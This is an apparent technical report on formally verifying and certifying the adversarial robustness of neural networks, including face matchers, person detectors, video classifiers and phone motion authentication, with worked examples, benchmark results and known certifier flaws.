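| Method | Score is at most | Threshold 0.78 | Threshold 0.72 | Budgets it certifies at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
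| Intervals | 0.80 | Not certified | Not certified | Below 0.08 |
| Linear bounds | 0.75 | Certified | Not certified | Below 0.09 |
| Splitting | 0.70 | Certified | Certified | Below 0.11 |

The last column comes from repeating the calculation with other values of ε. The network is equally robust in all three rows, but a better method can prove more of that robustness.

All three methods are sound, meaning they never certify a false property. Only splitting is also complete, meaning it settles every case given enough time. When intervals fail to certify the threshold of 0.72, the operator still doesn't know whether an attack exists. If the threshold were 0.68, splitting would show that an attack exists, because the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) scores above it.

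### Why complete methods are slow

The small network needed only one split because only one ReLU had an uncertain sign. With n such ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, so 50 can give about a million billion cases.

Cleverer methods skip most of these cases, but probably not always. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 result by Katz and others that finding the smallest input change that alters a ReLU network's decision is NP-complete. No known method for solving NP-complete problems avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case.

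One set of problems in the 2026 competition shows why verification is difficult. Its designer converted 100 logical formulas into ReLU networks, each with one hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output only if some choice of true and false values satisfies its formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every such formula. Typical problems are easier than the worst case, however, and four of the thirteen entries solved all 100.

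### Linear bounds for convolutional networks

CNN-Cert gives up completeness for speed. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, as in the worked example, and substitutes these bounds backwards one layer at a time until only the input pixels remain. The upper bound uses the upper line where a weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The result is a weighted sum of pixels, whose largest value within the budget is as easy to find as it was for the simplified face matcher.

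Earlier tools often rewrote a convolution as a fully connected layer, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. For a grey image of 112 × 112 pixels, that turns a filter with nine weights into a table of 157 million numbers, nearly all zero. Boopathy and colleagues showed that the substituted bounds keep the form of a convolution, so the table is unnecessary. Their tool, CNN-Cert, ran up to 17 times faster than the earlier method Fast-Lin and up to 366 times faster than one based on linear programming, with similar or better bounds. It also handles residual blocks, which add a block's input to its output, and pooling.

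The weakness is that errors accumulate through the network. If the range for one layer is too wide, the lines for the next are further apart than necessary.

Max-pooling makes this worse because its output depends on several inputs at once. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, present MaxLin, which uses tighter lines for this step. Suppose a pooling step takes the larger of p, which lies between 0 and 1, and q, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. An interval bound says only that the result is at most 1. MaxLin's upper bound is

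max(p, q) ≤ 0.4p + 0.6,

which is 1 when p is 1 but only 0.6 when p is 0. For the lower bound, it uses the input with the higher midpoint, which here is p.

MaxLin searches for the largest budget it can certify for an image by repeatedly raising or lowering ε. These budgets were up to 110.60% larger than CNN-Cert's. They were up to 39.94% larger than those of 3DCertify, a more precise tool, and MaxLin ran up to 5.13 times faster. These are best cases, and typical gains may be much smaller.

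Xiao and colleagues also report that MaxLin certified more images in less time than several methods that split the problem, including α,β-CROWN, now the leading verifier. Given unlimited time, a complete method would certify every image that MaxLin can, so the result probably reflects time limits and how well those tools handled max-pooling at the time.

### Following a whole set of images

Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, follow the entire set of possible images through the network instead of bounding one score. An ImageStar describes such a set as

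c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …,

where c is an ordinary image, each v is a pattern of change, and linear constraints limit the amounts α. If an attacker may change one pixel by up to 2 grey levels, for example, there is a single pattern that is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and α₁ runs from −2 to 2.

To pass an ImageStar through a convolution, the software applies the filter to c and to each pattern separately. The result is another ImageStar that describes the output exactly. When the sign of a ReLU's input depends on the α's, the exact method splits the set in two, so a layer with N such inputs can produce up to 2ᴺ sets. The approximate method avoids the split by adding a new variable and confining it to a triangle, whose upper edge is the same kind of line as in the worked example.

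Tran and colleagues compared the exact and approximate methods on VGG19, a large image classifier. They took a photograph of a bell pepper and added 98% of a change known to fool the network. The exact method found an input in the set that the network classified as a strawberry, while the approximate method was inconclusive. In another case, both methods proved the network robust, but the exact method took almost 30 minutes and the approximate one about three.

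These sets were extremely small. The image could change only along one fixed direction, by at most two ten-millionths of the original attack, so the proofs give almost no assurance against an attacker who can change every pixel independently. Tran and colleagues believe that all methods, including their own, scale to large networks "only for small input sets", and that researchers have paid too little attention to the size of the set.

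### Branch and bound

Most of the best current verifiers use branch and bound, which combines fast linear bounds with splitting. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, ahead of twelve other entries. It first runs an ordinary gradient attack, since one counterexample disproves the property. If the attack fails, the verifier computes a linear bound. If the bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into parts and bounds each one again, dropping the parts it proves.

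In the worked example, the threshold is 0.72, so the first bound of 0.75 fails. One split gives bounds of 0.70 and 0.60, which are both below the threshold and complete the proof.

Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image would give 2³⁰⁷² parts. For image networks, verifiers therefore usually split on whether the input to a ReLU is positive or negative.

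The two Greek letters stand for quantities that the software tunes to improve the bounds. The α's are the slopes of the lines below uncertain ReLUs, which may take any value from 0 to 1. Each split adds a constraint, such as h₂ ≥ 0, and the β's determine how heavily each constraint is weighted in the bound.

Verifiers are fast largely because they process many parts at once. A graphics card can handle tens of thousands at a time, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Researchers are also trying to reduce the number of parts. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a method that finds in advance which ReLU signs follow from others, so that the verifier can skip impossible combinations. With this step added, α,β-CROWN proved more properties on all four collections tested, and the step took at most 6% of the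 running time.

*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) lists three possible results from the software: "true", "false" and "unknown", where "unknown" includes cases in which the software stopped at its time limit. An assessor should report the unknown cases separately and not count them as certified.

### What verifiers can certify in 2026

The best evidence on current limits comes from six convolutional networks in the 2026 competition. Their developers used certified training, which makes a network both harder to attack and easier to prove robust. The problems' designer then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network provably classifies correctly under every change within the budget.

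| Images and budget | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

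CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes. Even on these small images, certifying a budget of 8 grey levels leaves a network that classifies only 57% of images correctly before any attack.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one but many more undecided cases. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%. The wide network could therefore be more robust, and a buyer who chose by certified accuracy would be choosing partly by how easy each network is to analyse.

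Two more sets of problems in the competition used small colour images. One paired CIFAR-100 images, which are the same size as CIFAR-10's, with networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. α,β-CROWN settled 160 of its 200 problems within 100 seconds each, proving 127 properties and finding 33 counterexamples. The other set paired TinyImageNet images with a network of 3.6 million weights, and α,β-CROWN settled 177 of 200. The tool's developers designed both sets and left out images that a basic linear bound could certify, so these rates understate how often it would settle problems from an ordinary sample. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* used networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million weights on the same kinds of images.

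α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which has 138 million weights and takes 150,528 input values. That sounds like a breakthrough in scale, but some of the properties allow a change to only one pixel. As with ImageStar, the size of a network means little without the size of the input set.

### How this compares with faces, cameras and phones

Mahmoudifar's face system takes a colour crop of 160 × 160 pixels, or 76,800 values, which is 25 times as many as a CIFAR image. The proof would also have to cover the comparison of two embeddings. None of the competition's problems uses a face recognition network.

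Certifying that system would take a more robust network, not just more computing power. Mahmoudifar's stronger attack reversed 82.5% of correct impostor decisions with a change of about 1.3 grey levels. A sound verifier cannot certify a decision that an attack has reversed, so for changes of that size it could certify at most 17.5% of those decisions. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that training a more robust network would reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

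The closest verification problem to person detection uses a cut-down version of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network inside. α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 cases that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. But the input is only 52 × 52 pixels. If software shrank a frame 1,080 pixels high to that size, a person 200 pixels tall would be about 10 pixels tall. The result is therefore not evidence about a full-size detector on a street camera.

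Motion sensors look more promising. CNNAuth's two-second window contains 200 readings of six numbers, or 1,200 values, fewer than half as many as a CIFAR image. The competition also includes a similar aviation problem, in which small convolutional networks read 400 to 800 sensor values and estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Seven entries settled all 62 cases. Some of those cases let only 2 to 16 readings vary, and CNNAuth adds a Fourier transform and a separate classifier, so the results would not carry over directly. Still, developers could probably get useful certificates soonest for phone authentication. Such a certificate would cover small changes to an impostor's signal but not a replay of the owner's signal.

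### When the certifier is wrong

A robustness certificate can be wrong if the program that issues it is flawed. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make an earlier certifier, by Leino and colleagues, approve decisions that were not robust.

That certifier relies on a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how much the gap between two outputs can change per unit of input change. If the winning output leads by more than ε·L, no input change of size ε or less can overturn the decision. With a lead of 0.5 and L = 2, for example, the decision is safe for any ε below 0.25. If the value used for L is too low, the certifier can issue false certificates.

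The first flaw was in the calculation of L, where the software added a billionth to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless unless the length is tiny. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary network for reading handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's decisions essentially unchanged. The certifier then rated the network as both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. A dishonest supplier could use this trick to sell a fragile model as certified robust.

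The second flaw was that when all the outputs were equal, the certifier approved the decision for any budget, although a tie is the least robust result possible. Someone with full access to the network can search for an input that produces a tie.

The third was rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Very small numbers can also round to zero. In a network with tiny weights, the software calculated L as 0, so it certified every decision against every possible change.

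Even with these bugs fixed, the method itself would have a flaw. The certifier estimated how much each layer can stretch a vector by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the layer's weights. The estimate approaches the true value from below. For a layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, the true value is 2, and power iteration starting from (1, 1) gives 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. A slightly low estimate is acceptable in training but can invalidate a proof. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. For the same layer it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, so stopping early weakens the certificate but does not make it false.

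They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. Their program still certified nearly as many test images of digits as the earlier software did on the same model, 95.74% against 95.76%. Calculating L took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10, but it has to be done only once. After that, certifying each decision takes about 8 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a live system.

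The CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.7% of images correctly, and 35.95% were both correctly classified and certified. The allowed change had a total Euclidean length of at most 0.141. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 0.65 of a grey level per value, so the result cannot be compared with those for 2/255. The certifier does not yet support convolutional layers, and its proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds.

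Some current verifiers also give wrong answers. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen entries gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although an AI system wrote it for its developers in about two months.

Even these counts may be too low, because the organisers often do not know the right answer and can catch a false proof only if another entry finds a counterexample. An entry called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks, but the designers had already removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof was unlikely to be detected. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Its 200 proofs may be valid,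 but its score is only weak evidence of that.

Rounding also causes disputes about counterexamples. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different scores, so an input very close to the threshold may pass on one and fail on the other. The organisers now run every claimed counterexample on a fixed software version. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the entry still gets its points, but they do not use it to declare another entry's proof wrong.

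An operator cannot settle such cases with a rule, because the deployed system will decide one way or the other. A sensible precaution is to prove slightly more than necessary. If the system accepts scores above 0.64, for example, the assessor could require a proof that impostors stay below 0.639. This margin is enough if rounding on the deployed hardware shifts the score by less than 0.001. The assessor should also run a second, independently written verifier. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every entry to supply a proof that a separate program can check, so that users would have to trust only the checker.

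## Proving robustness for face pairs, person detectors and video clips

Most proofs in the verification competition show that one class keeps the highest score. A face matcher compares a similarity score with a threshold, a detector returns a set of boxes, and a video classifier gives one label to a whole clip, so each needs its own property to prove. Cameras also cause changes, such as tilting or darkening the whole picture, that are poorly described by a limit on how much each pixel can change.

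### From an embedding to a decision

Let t be a stored template and a the embedding of a new image, both of length one, so that their cosine similarity is simply a·t. If an attacker alters the image and its embedding becomes a′, the score changes by (a′ − a)·t. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

|a′·t − a·t| ≤ |a′ − a| · |t| = |a′ − a|.

If the embedding moves by at most d, the score also moves by at most d. An impostor who scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.64 is still rejected as long as d is below 0.14.

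This bound does not depend on the template, so an assessor can prove one value of d for a passer-by's face and use it for all 15,000 photographs on a watchlist. If the face's highest score against the list is below τ − d, no change within the budget can set off an alert. This holds only while the templates are fixed. If the attacker can also move the template by up to e, the bound becomes d + e.

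The simple bound is loose when the score is high, and working with angles gives a tighter one. Suppose a genuine user scores 0.90 and d is 0.3. Under the simple bound, the score could fall to 0.60, below the threshold of 0.64. But a score of 0.90 means an angle of 25.8 degrees between the embedding and the template, and moving a unit vector by 0.3 turns it by at most 17.3 degrees. The new angle is at most 43.1 degrees, so the score is at least 0.73 and the decision cannot change.

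Many networks produce an embedding and then scale it to length one. The proof has to cover this scaling too, because it can magnify a change. If the raw embedding moves by 1, the scaled one moves by only about 0.1 when the raw length is 10, but can rotate by nearly 90 degrees when the raw length is 1.

One way to find d is a Lipschitz bound L, the kind that Tobler and colleagues' certifier uses for classifiers. If the embedding never moves more than L times as far as the image does, the decision is safe against every change whose Euclidean length is below

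|s − τ| / L.

Designers can build such a limit into a network. If no layer stretches distances, including the final scaling, L is at most 1.

This would be demanding for Mahmoudifar's face system, whose average impostor pair scored 0.236 below the threshold. With L = 1, such a pair would be guaranteed to stay below the threshold if an attacker changed a single pixel value by up to 30 grey levels, or all 76,800 values by up to about a tenth of a level each. Covering the largest budget in that study, 1.3 levels at every value, would require an L of about 0.085 or less.

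Geometry does not rule out such a network. Two embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart. Two photographs that differ by 64 grey levels at every value are about 139 apart on the scale the network uses, and 139 × 0.085 is nearly 12. This is well above 2, so the network could still separate different people. Accuracy is probably the harder problem, as it was for the network that Tobler and colleagues certified on small colour images.

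A verifier can also bound the score directly, by treating the template as the weights of one more layer. This usually gives a tighter bound, because it ignores movements of the embedding that do not affect the score. But the verifier has to repeat the last part of the proof for every template.

### Lighting and position as extra layers

Suppose a change of light multiplies every pixel by a contrast factor μ between 0.9 and 1.1 and adds a brightness ν between −10 and 10:

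p′ = μp + ν.

A pixel of 100 can then take any value from 80 to 120, and a pixel of 200 any value from 170 to 230. A pixel budget that covers both would have to be 30, which would also let the first pixel rise to 130 while the second falls to 170. No change of this kind could do that, so a network might fail on such images and still work correctly under every real change of light.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, avoid this problem by adding the change to the front of the network as extra layers. The unknowns are then μ and ν instead of thousands of pixels. To encode a shift of the image, they use one 0-or-1 variable for each possible shift and require exactly one to equal 1. Each new pixel is the sum of the candidate pixels, each multiplied by its variable, so it equals the pixel from the chosen shift.

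The method encodes the extra layers and the network together as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a yes-or-no variable that indicates whether its input is positive. A standard solver then searches for values that give another class the highest score. If no solution exists, the network is robust for that image and range of changes.

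The test used a 1,481-node network that classifies handwritten digits with 93% accuracy. For each range of shifts, sizes or lighting, the solver had 200 seconds per image to check 100 correctly classified images. Depending on the range, it reached a result for 5 to 100 of them but proved only 0 to 7 robust. Even for the mildest lighting change, it proved only 2 robust.

These counts are not reliable enough to compare the ranges. In a few cases, more images are reported as robust for a wide range than for a narrower range inside it, which is impossible even allowing for timeouts. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also let every pixel vary by up to ρ to imitate shifts by a fraction of a pixel. They do not report the value of ρ, and a large one could account for many of the failures.

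### Checking every possible image

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that can prove robustness to rotation without looking inside the network. The infinitely many angles between −2 and 2 degrees produce only a finite number of different images, because a digital image has a limited number of pixel positions and very similar angles round to the same image. VeriVis works out the angles at which any pixel moves to a new position, produces one image for each case and runs the system on all of them.

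The table shows how many images this takes for a 224 × 224 pixel picture, and how long the checks took with the VGG-19 classifier.

| Change | Range | Images to check, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 grey levels | 200 | 5 seconds |
| Contrast | Half to double | 32,512 | 4 minutes |
| A fixed object covering part of the image | Every position | 33,856 | 4 minutes |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 12 minutes |
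| Size | 99% to 101% | 244,036 | 30 minutes |
| Shear | Up to 1% | 250,000 | 31 minutes |

Pei and colleagues tested six image classifiers, four networks that steer cars and five commercial services, and found errors in all fifteen. They report that VeriVis verified 31.7% of images on average. This matches the average for one classifier, MobileNet, across four types of image change. MobileNet was 70.7% accurate on the unaltered images. One of the four changes was reflection, which includes turning the photograph upside down, so some of the failures would not matter to a surveillance operator.

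The method needs only the system's final answer, so it suits products whose makers reveal nothing about the network, such as the police systems, and it can cover face detection, cropping and matching together. Pei and colleagues did not test any face or surveillance system, but the commercial services they did test cost $0.001 per query, and Amazon's took 0.8 seconds to answer. At those rates, checking every brightness level for one image would cost 20 cents and take under three minutes. Checking every rotation would cost about $95 and take 21 hours.

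Checking combinations of changes takes much longer. Combining every rotation with every brightness level produces 19 million images, which take 31 hours to process with VGG-19. Checking small independent changes to every pixel is infeasible. Even if each pixel can change by at most one grey level, it has three possible values, so a picture with n pixels has 3ⁿ versions.

The guarantee also applies only to images that VeriVis can produce. VeriVis moves each pixel to the nearest whole position, but a tilted camera records a blend of neighbouring points, so the real tilted picture is usually not among the images checked. An operator could reduce this problem by repeating the check with other rounding and blending rules, but should still test with the camera itself.

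### Faces that turn, blink or put on glasses

No simple formula describes how an image changes when someone closes their eyes. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, use a generative model to describe it. Such a model G turns a short list of numbers z into an image. Moving z in a suitable direction v might close the eyes gradually, so the images to check are

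G(z + αv), with α running from 0 to a chosen limit.

This is a straight line, and a network made of linear steps and ReLUs turns a straight line into a chain of straight pieces. For example, the small network from the previous section has the score ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃). If x₁ stays at 0.8 and x₃ at 0.4 while x₂ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the score falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.4 and then stays at 0.4. The two pieces join where x₂ is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.45, the system accepts exactly the first sixth of the line.

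Following a network's decision along one line takes far less computation than following it across a region with thousands of dimensions. For a fixed number of layers, the computation grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the network's width. This method also gives the share of the line on which the decision stays the same, which is more detailed than "robust" or "not robust".

For the line to represent the intended change, moving along it must alter only one feature, and do so gradually. Yuan and colleagues find the directions by analysing how G responds to small changes in z. They then retrain G with a penalty that makes points halfway along a line produce images halfway between those at its ends. Their framework, GCERT, passes the line through G and the network under test.

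They tested a network that takes two face photographs and estimates the probability that both show the same person. They chose 100 pairs of 64 × 64 pixel photographs at random and altered one photograph in each. The table gives proved bounds on the share of altered images that left the decision unchanged:

| Change | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the face | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
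| Size of the nose | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Opening or closing the eyes, or adding glasses | 60.3% | 69.7% |

The upper bounds are as useful as the lower ones because they show that at least 30% of the changes around the eyes reversed the decision. This network therefore had a serious weakness even without an adversarial pattern. But the results do not separate pairs of the same person from pairs of strangers, so they do not show whether glasses mostly prevented recognition or caused false matches.

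A high share of safe images does not certify robustness either. If 97.6% of the images are safe, an attacker who can choose freely may pick one of the remaining 2.4%. The share is a better guide to robustness under ordinary variation, but only if all points on the line are about equally likely.

The proof is exact for the images that G generates, but G is a trained network. Yuan and colleagues ran 10,000 random checks of whether shifts, rotations and similar changes happened gradually, and all passed. For faces, they judged this by looking at examples. A real person closing their eyes may look different from any image on the line, and Sharif and colleagues' patterned eyeglass frames are almost certainly not on it. An assessor could photograph volunteers with and without glasses and check how closely G can reproduce the pictures.

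The set of images considered can greatly affect the result. Networks that Yuan and colleagues trained to read digits tolerated average shifts of 6.5 to 9.3 pixels, while Kouvaros and Lomuscio could not prove any digit robust to one-pixel shifts. The two studies used different networks, but they also considered different sets of images. Yuan and colleagues used images along a smooth line, while Kouvaros and Lomuscio combined shifts in two directions and allowed extra variation in every pixel.

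For outdoor cameras, weather may matter more than small shifts. Yuan and colleagues also applied simulated fog to 256 × 128 pixel images from a car's camera and tried to prove that the steering decision stayed the same. They succeeded for about 96% of images in light fog and 62% in heavy fog. Their method for this test is incomplete, so the decision may also be unchanged for some of the remaining images.

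### Boxes around people

A detector can fail by giving an object the wrong label, putting its box in the wrong place, missing it or reporting an object that is not there. *Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) expresses each of these failures as a property that an existing verifier can check.

The box's position is the hardest part, because IoU involves a division. Raviv and colleagues avoid it by multiplying out. With I for the shared area and U for the total area, IoU is above 0.5 exactly when

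I − 0.5·U > 0.

The width of the shared area comes from the edges of the boxes:

max(0, smaller right edge − larger left edge),

and the height works in the same way. Networks already use maximum operations, so these steps can become extra layers. The area is still width times height, and the verifier has to bound that product too.

Bounding each edge separately can waste much of the allowance. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high. If the predicted box keeps its size and only slides sideways, it can move 33 pixels before the IoU falls to 0.5. But if a verifier knows only that each edge moves by at most r pixels, it must allow for all four moving inwards at once, which leaves an IoU of

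(100 − 2r)(200 − 2r) / 20,000.

This stays above 0.5 only while r is 19 or less.

Raviv and colleagues first tried to verify the medium-sized YOLOv5 detector without adding these layers. They had to shrink the photographs to 64 × 48 pixels to fit into memory, and every run ended in a counterexample or a timeout. They mention proofs of robustness for YOLOv5 in their conclusion but report none in their results.

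The extra layers worked better on two smaller networks, one that finds digits in images of 90 × 90 pixels and one that finds runways in images of 256 × 256. For both, Raviv and colleagues report proofs at a noise level of 0.0001 and counterexamples at 0.01. They say this held for every image but don't give the number of images or the percentage of cases settled.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a perturbation of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a grey level, so saving the picture as an ordinary file would erase any change that small. The proof therefore doesn't protect against anyone who submits a picture. The failures at 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, are much more informative.

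When several objects are in view, the property must also match each box to one object. Raviv and colleagues approximate this yes-or-no matching with a smooth curve and acknowledge that the approximation makes the proof incomplete. Their printed condition for at least one correct detection requires a sum of non-negative terms to be at least zero. This is always true, so a verifier would "prove" it even for a detector that finds nothing. The condition is presumably a misprint, but it shows why an assessor should test the property itself on a detector known to fail.

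*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a verification tool that also includes ImageStar, uses a statistical approach for detectors that its exact methods cannot handle. It runs the network on 9,230 random inputs from the allowed set to estimate the region in which the outputs fall. With at least 99.9% confidence, a new random input from that set has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output in that region.

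On a small YOLO detector with a budget of 1/255, all three properties tested passed in about two minutes each. However, an attacker can search for the worst change, which can shift a score far more than random changes do, as it did for the simplified face matcher. A statistical guarantee of this kind could miss such an attack. α,β-CROWN also deterministically proved 66 of what appear to be the same 72 cases, so most of this benchmark did not need a statistical guarantee.

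### Motion in a video

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, limit how much an attacker may change a clip's motion rather than its pixels. They represent motion as optical flow, which estimates how far and in which direction each point moves from one frame to the next. They look for the maximum safe radius, the distance from the clip's original flow to the nearest altered flow that changes the network's label.

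They compute an upper and a lower bound on this distance. For the upper bound, they use a gradient search to find an adversarial example, since the true distance can be no larger than the distance to that example. For the lower bound, they divide the possible flows into a grid and search outwards from the original. They describe this search as a game between two cooperating players, where one picks a pair of frames and the other picks how to change the flow between them.

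The classifier combined a convolutional network for single frames with an LSTM that reads the frames in order. It sampled one frame of 224 × 224 pixels per second. These are the bounds for two clips:

| Clip | Safe below | Known failure at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 | 5,670.31 | 107 |
| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 | 2,100.45 | 14 |

The gap is so wide that the true radius for the hammer throw is almost unknown. Narrowing it would be slow, because the gradient search took about 30 minutes per frame and single updates of the lower bound eventually took hours.

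The lower bounds also depend on the grid being fine enough that the search misses no adversarial example between its points. Choosing the spacing requires the network's Lipschitz constant and a rule for converting a distance in flow into a distance in pixels. Wu and Kwiatkowska leave that conversion open because it depends on how the software computes the flow, so the guarantee is conditional until someone supplies it.

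Large distances can also describe very small changes. Wu and Kwiatkowska report that the hammer throw clip is safe against any brightening with a Euclidean length below 548.68. A colour frame of this size has 150,528 values, so brightening one whole frame by a single grey level has a length of 388. The guarantee therefore covers a brightening of about 1.4 levels in one frame, or one level in each of two, which is far less than a passing cloud would cause.

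### Sets of whole clips

VolumeStar, one of the methods in NNV3, sets limits directly on pixel values. It extends ImageStar from single images to video, so the central image becomes a clip and each pattern of change can span several frames.

This suits three-dimensional convolutions, whose filters cover a small area in several successive frames. As with ImageStar, the software can apply these filters exactly and needs to approximate only at ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative.

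Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on a network that classifies four-frame clips of handwritten digits:

| Budget per pixel | Proved robust | Undecided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 36 seconds |
| 2/255 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 38 seconds |
| 3/255 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 36 seconds |

The result is promising because the budget covers independent changes to every pixel in every frame, including patterns that flicker. But with only ten clips tested, NNV3 might prove anywhere from about 35% to 93% of a larger sample robust. The number of proofs did not fall as the budget grew, so the test does not show how large a change the method can handle.

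Surveillance video is much larger than the digit clips. If every pixel can vary, each needs its own pattern. Four grey frames of 32 × 32 pixels need 4,096 patterns, while one second of grey video at 224 × 224 pixels and 25 frames a second needs about 1.25 million. Tumlin and colleagues say that extra frames and larger pictures increase memory use and computing time. NNV3 supports the layer types in C3D and I3D, the action classifiers that Song and colleagues defended, but the published clip results cover only the digits.

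An operator could reduce the number of patterns by describing a more specific threat. If the only possible change is to brighten or darken every frame of a clip by the same amount, one pattern is enough. A set of shirt designs might need a few dozen patterns, each following the wearer from frame to frame. The proof would then cover only combinations of those designs, but it would allow much stronger changes than three grey levels.

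### Movement signals from a phone

None of these six studies tests a network for continuous authentication, but the embedding bound can extend to a system such as CNNAuth. CNNAuth reduces its features to 25 numbers with ordinary principal component analysis, which never increases the distance between two samples. If the features move by at most d, so do the 25 numbers.

Suppose the one-class support vector machine that makes the decision uses the common Gaussian kernel. Its score is then a weighted sum of terms exp(−γr²), where r is the distance to one of the owner's stored samples. Each term changes fastest when r = 1/√(2γ), at a rate of √(2γ/e), where e is about 2.718. If the weights add up to W, the score can change by at most

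W · √(2γ/e) · d.

With W = 1, γ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, that is about 0.06. An impostor whose score is below the acceptance boundary by more than this is still rejected. If the software rescales the features, the calculation must also include the rescaling.

The published test closest to phone sensor data is again the verification competition's set of aviation problems. NNV3 proved 10 of 62 properties, found counterexamples to 47 and left 5 undecided. These appear to be the same 62 cases that seven competition entries settled completely. If so, the network violated the property in most of them. Verifiers may well be fast enough for a phone's sensor data, but an assessor should expect them to refute many of the properties unless the developers have trained the network to be robust.

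## Certifying with random noise and against patches

A verifier has to follow every layer of a network, so larger networks take more work to verify. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it can handle networks of any size or design. But its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence and applies to a slower, noisier version of the system.

### Voting over noisy copies

The standard form of the method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The software makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a true share of at least p, and p is above one half, then no change to the input with a Euclidean length below

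σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of normally distributed values fall. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and 2.33 for 99%.

The formula describes the worst case. The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and the network gives the winning answer for a share p of them. An attacker who changes the input shifts the whole cloud by some distance r. The share falls fastest if the region where the network gives the winning answer ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. This boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original centre of the cloud, so the winning answer keeps its majority as long as r is smaller than that. If the region has any other shape, the winning answer loses its majority later or not at all.

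With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58 for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. This covers a change of 148 grey levels to a single value. It does not cover a change of one level to all 76,800 values of a 160 × 160 colour image, because that change has a length of √76,800 / 255, or about 1.09.

The software can only estimate p, so it uses a lower confidence bound, which depends on the number of copies. The table shows results at 99.9% confidence for the best case, in which every copy gets the same answer.

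| Copies | Bound on p | Radius | Change to every value, with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.35 grey levels |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ | 0.57 grey levels |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ | 0.74 grey levels |

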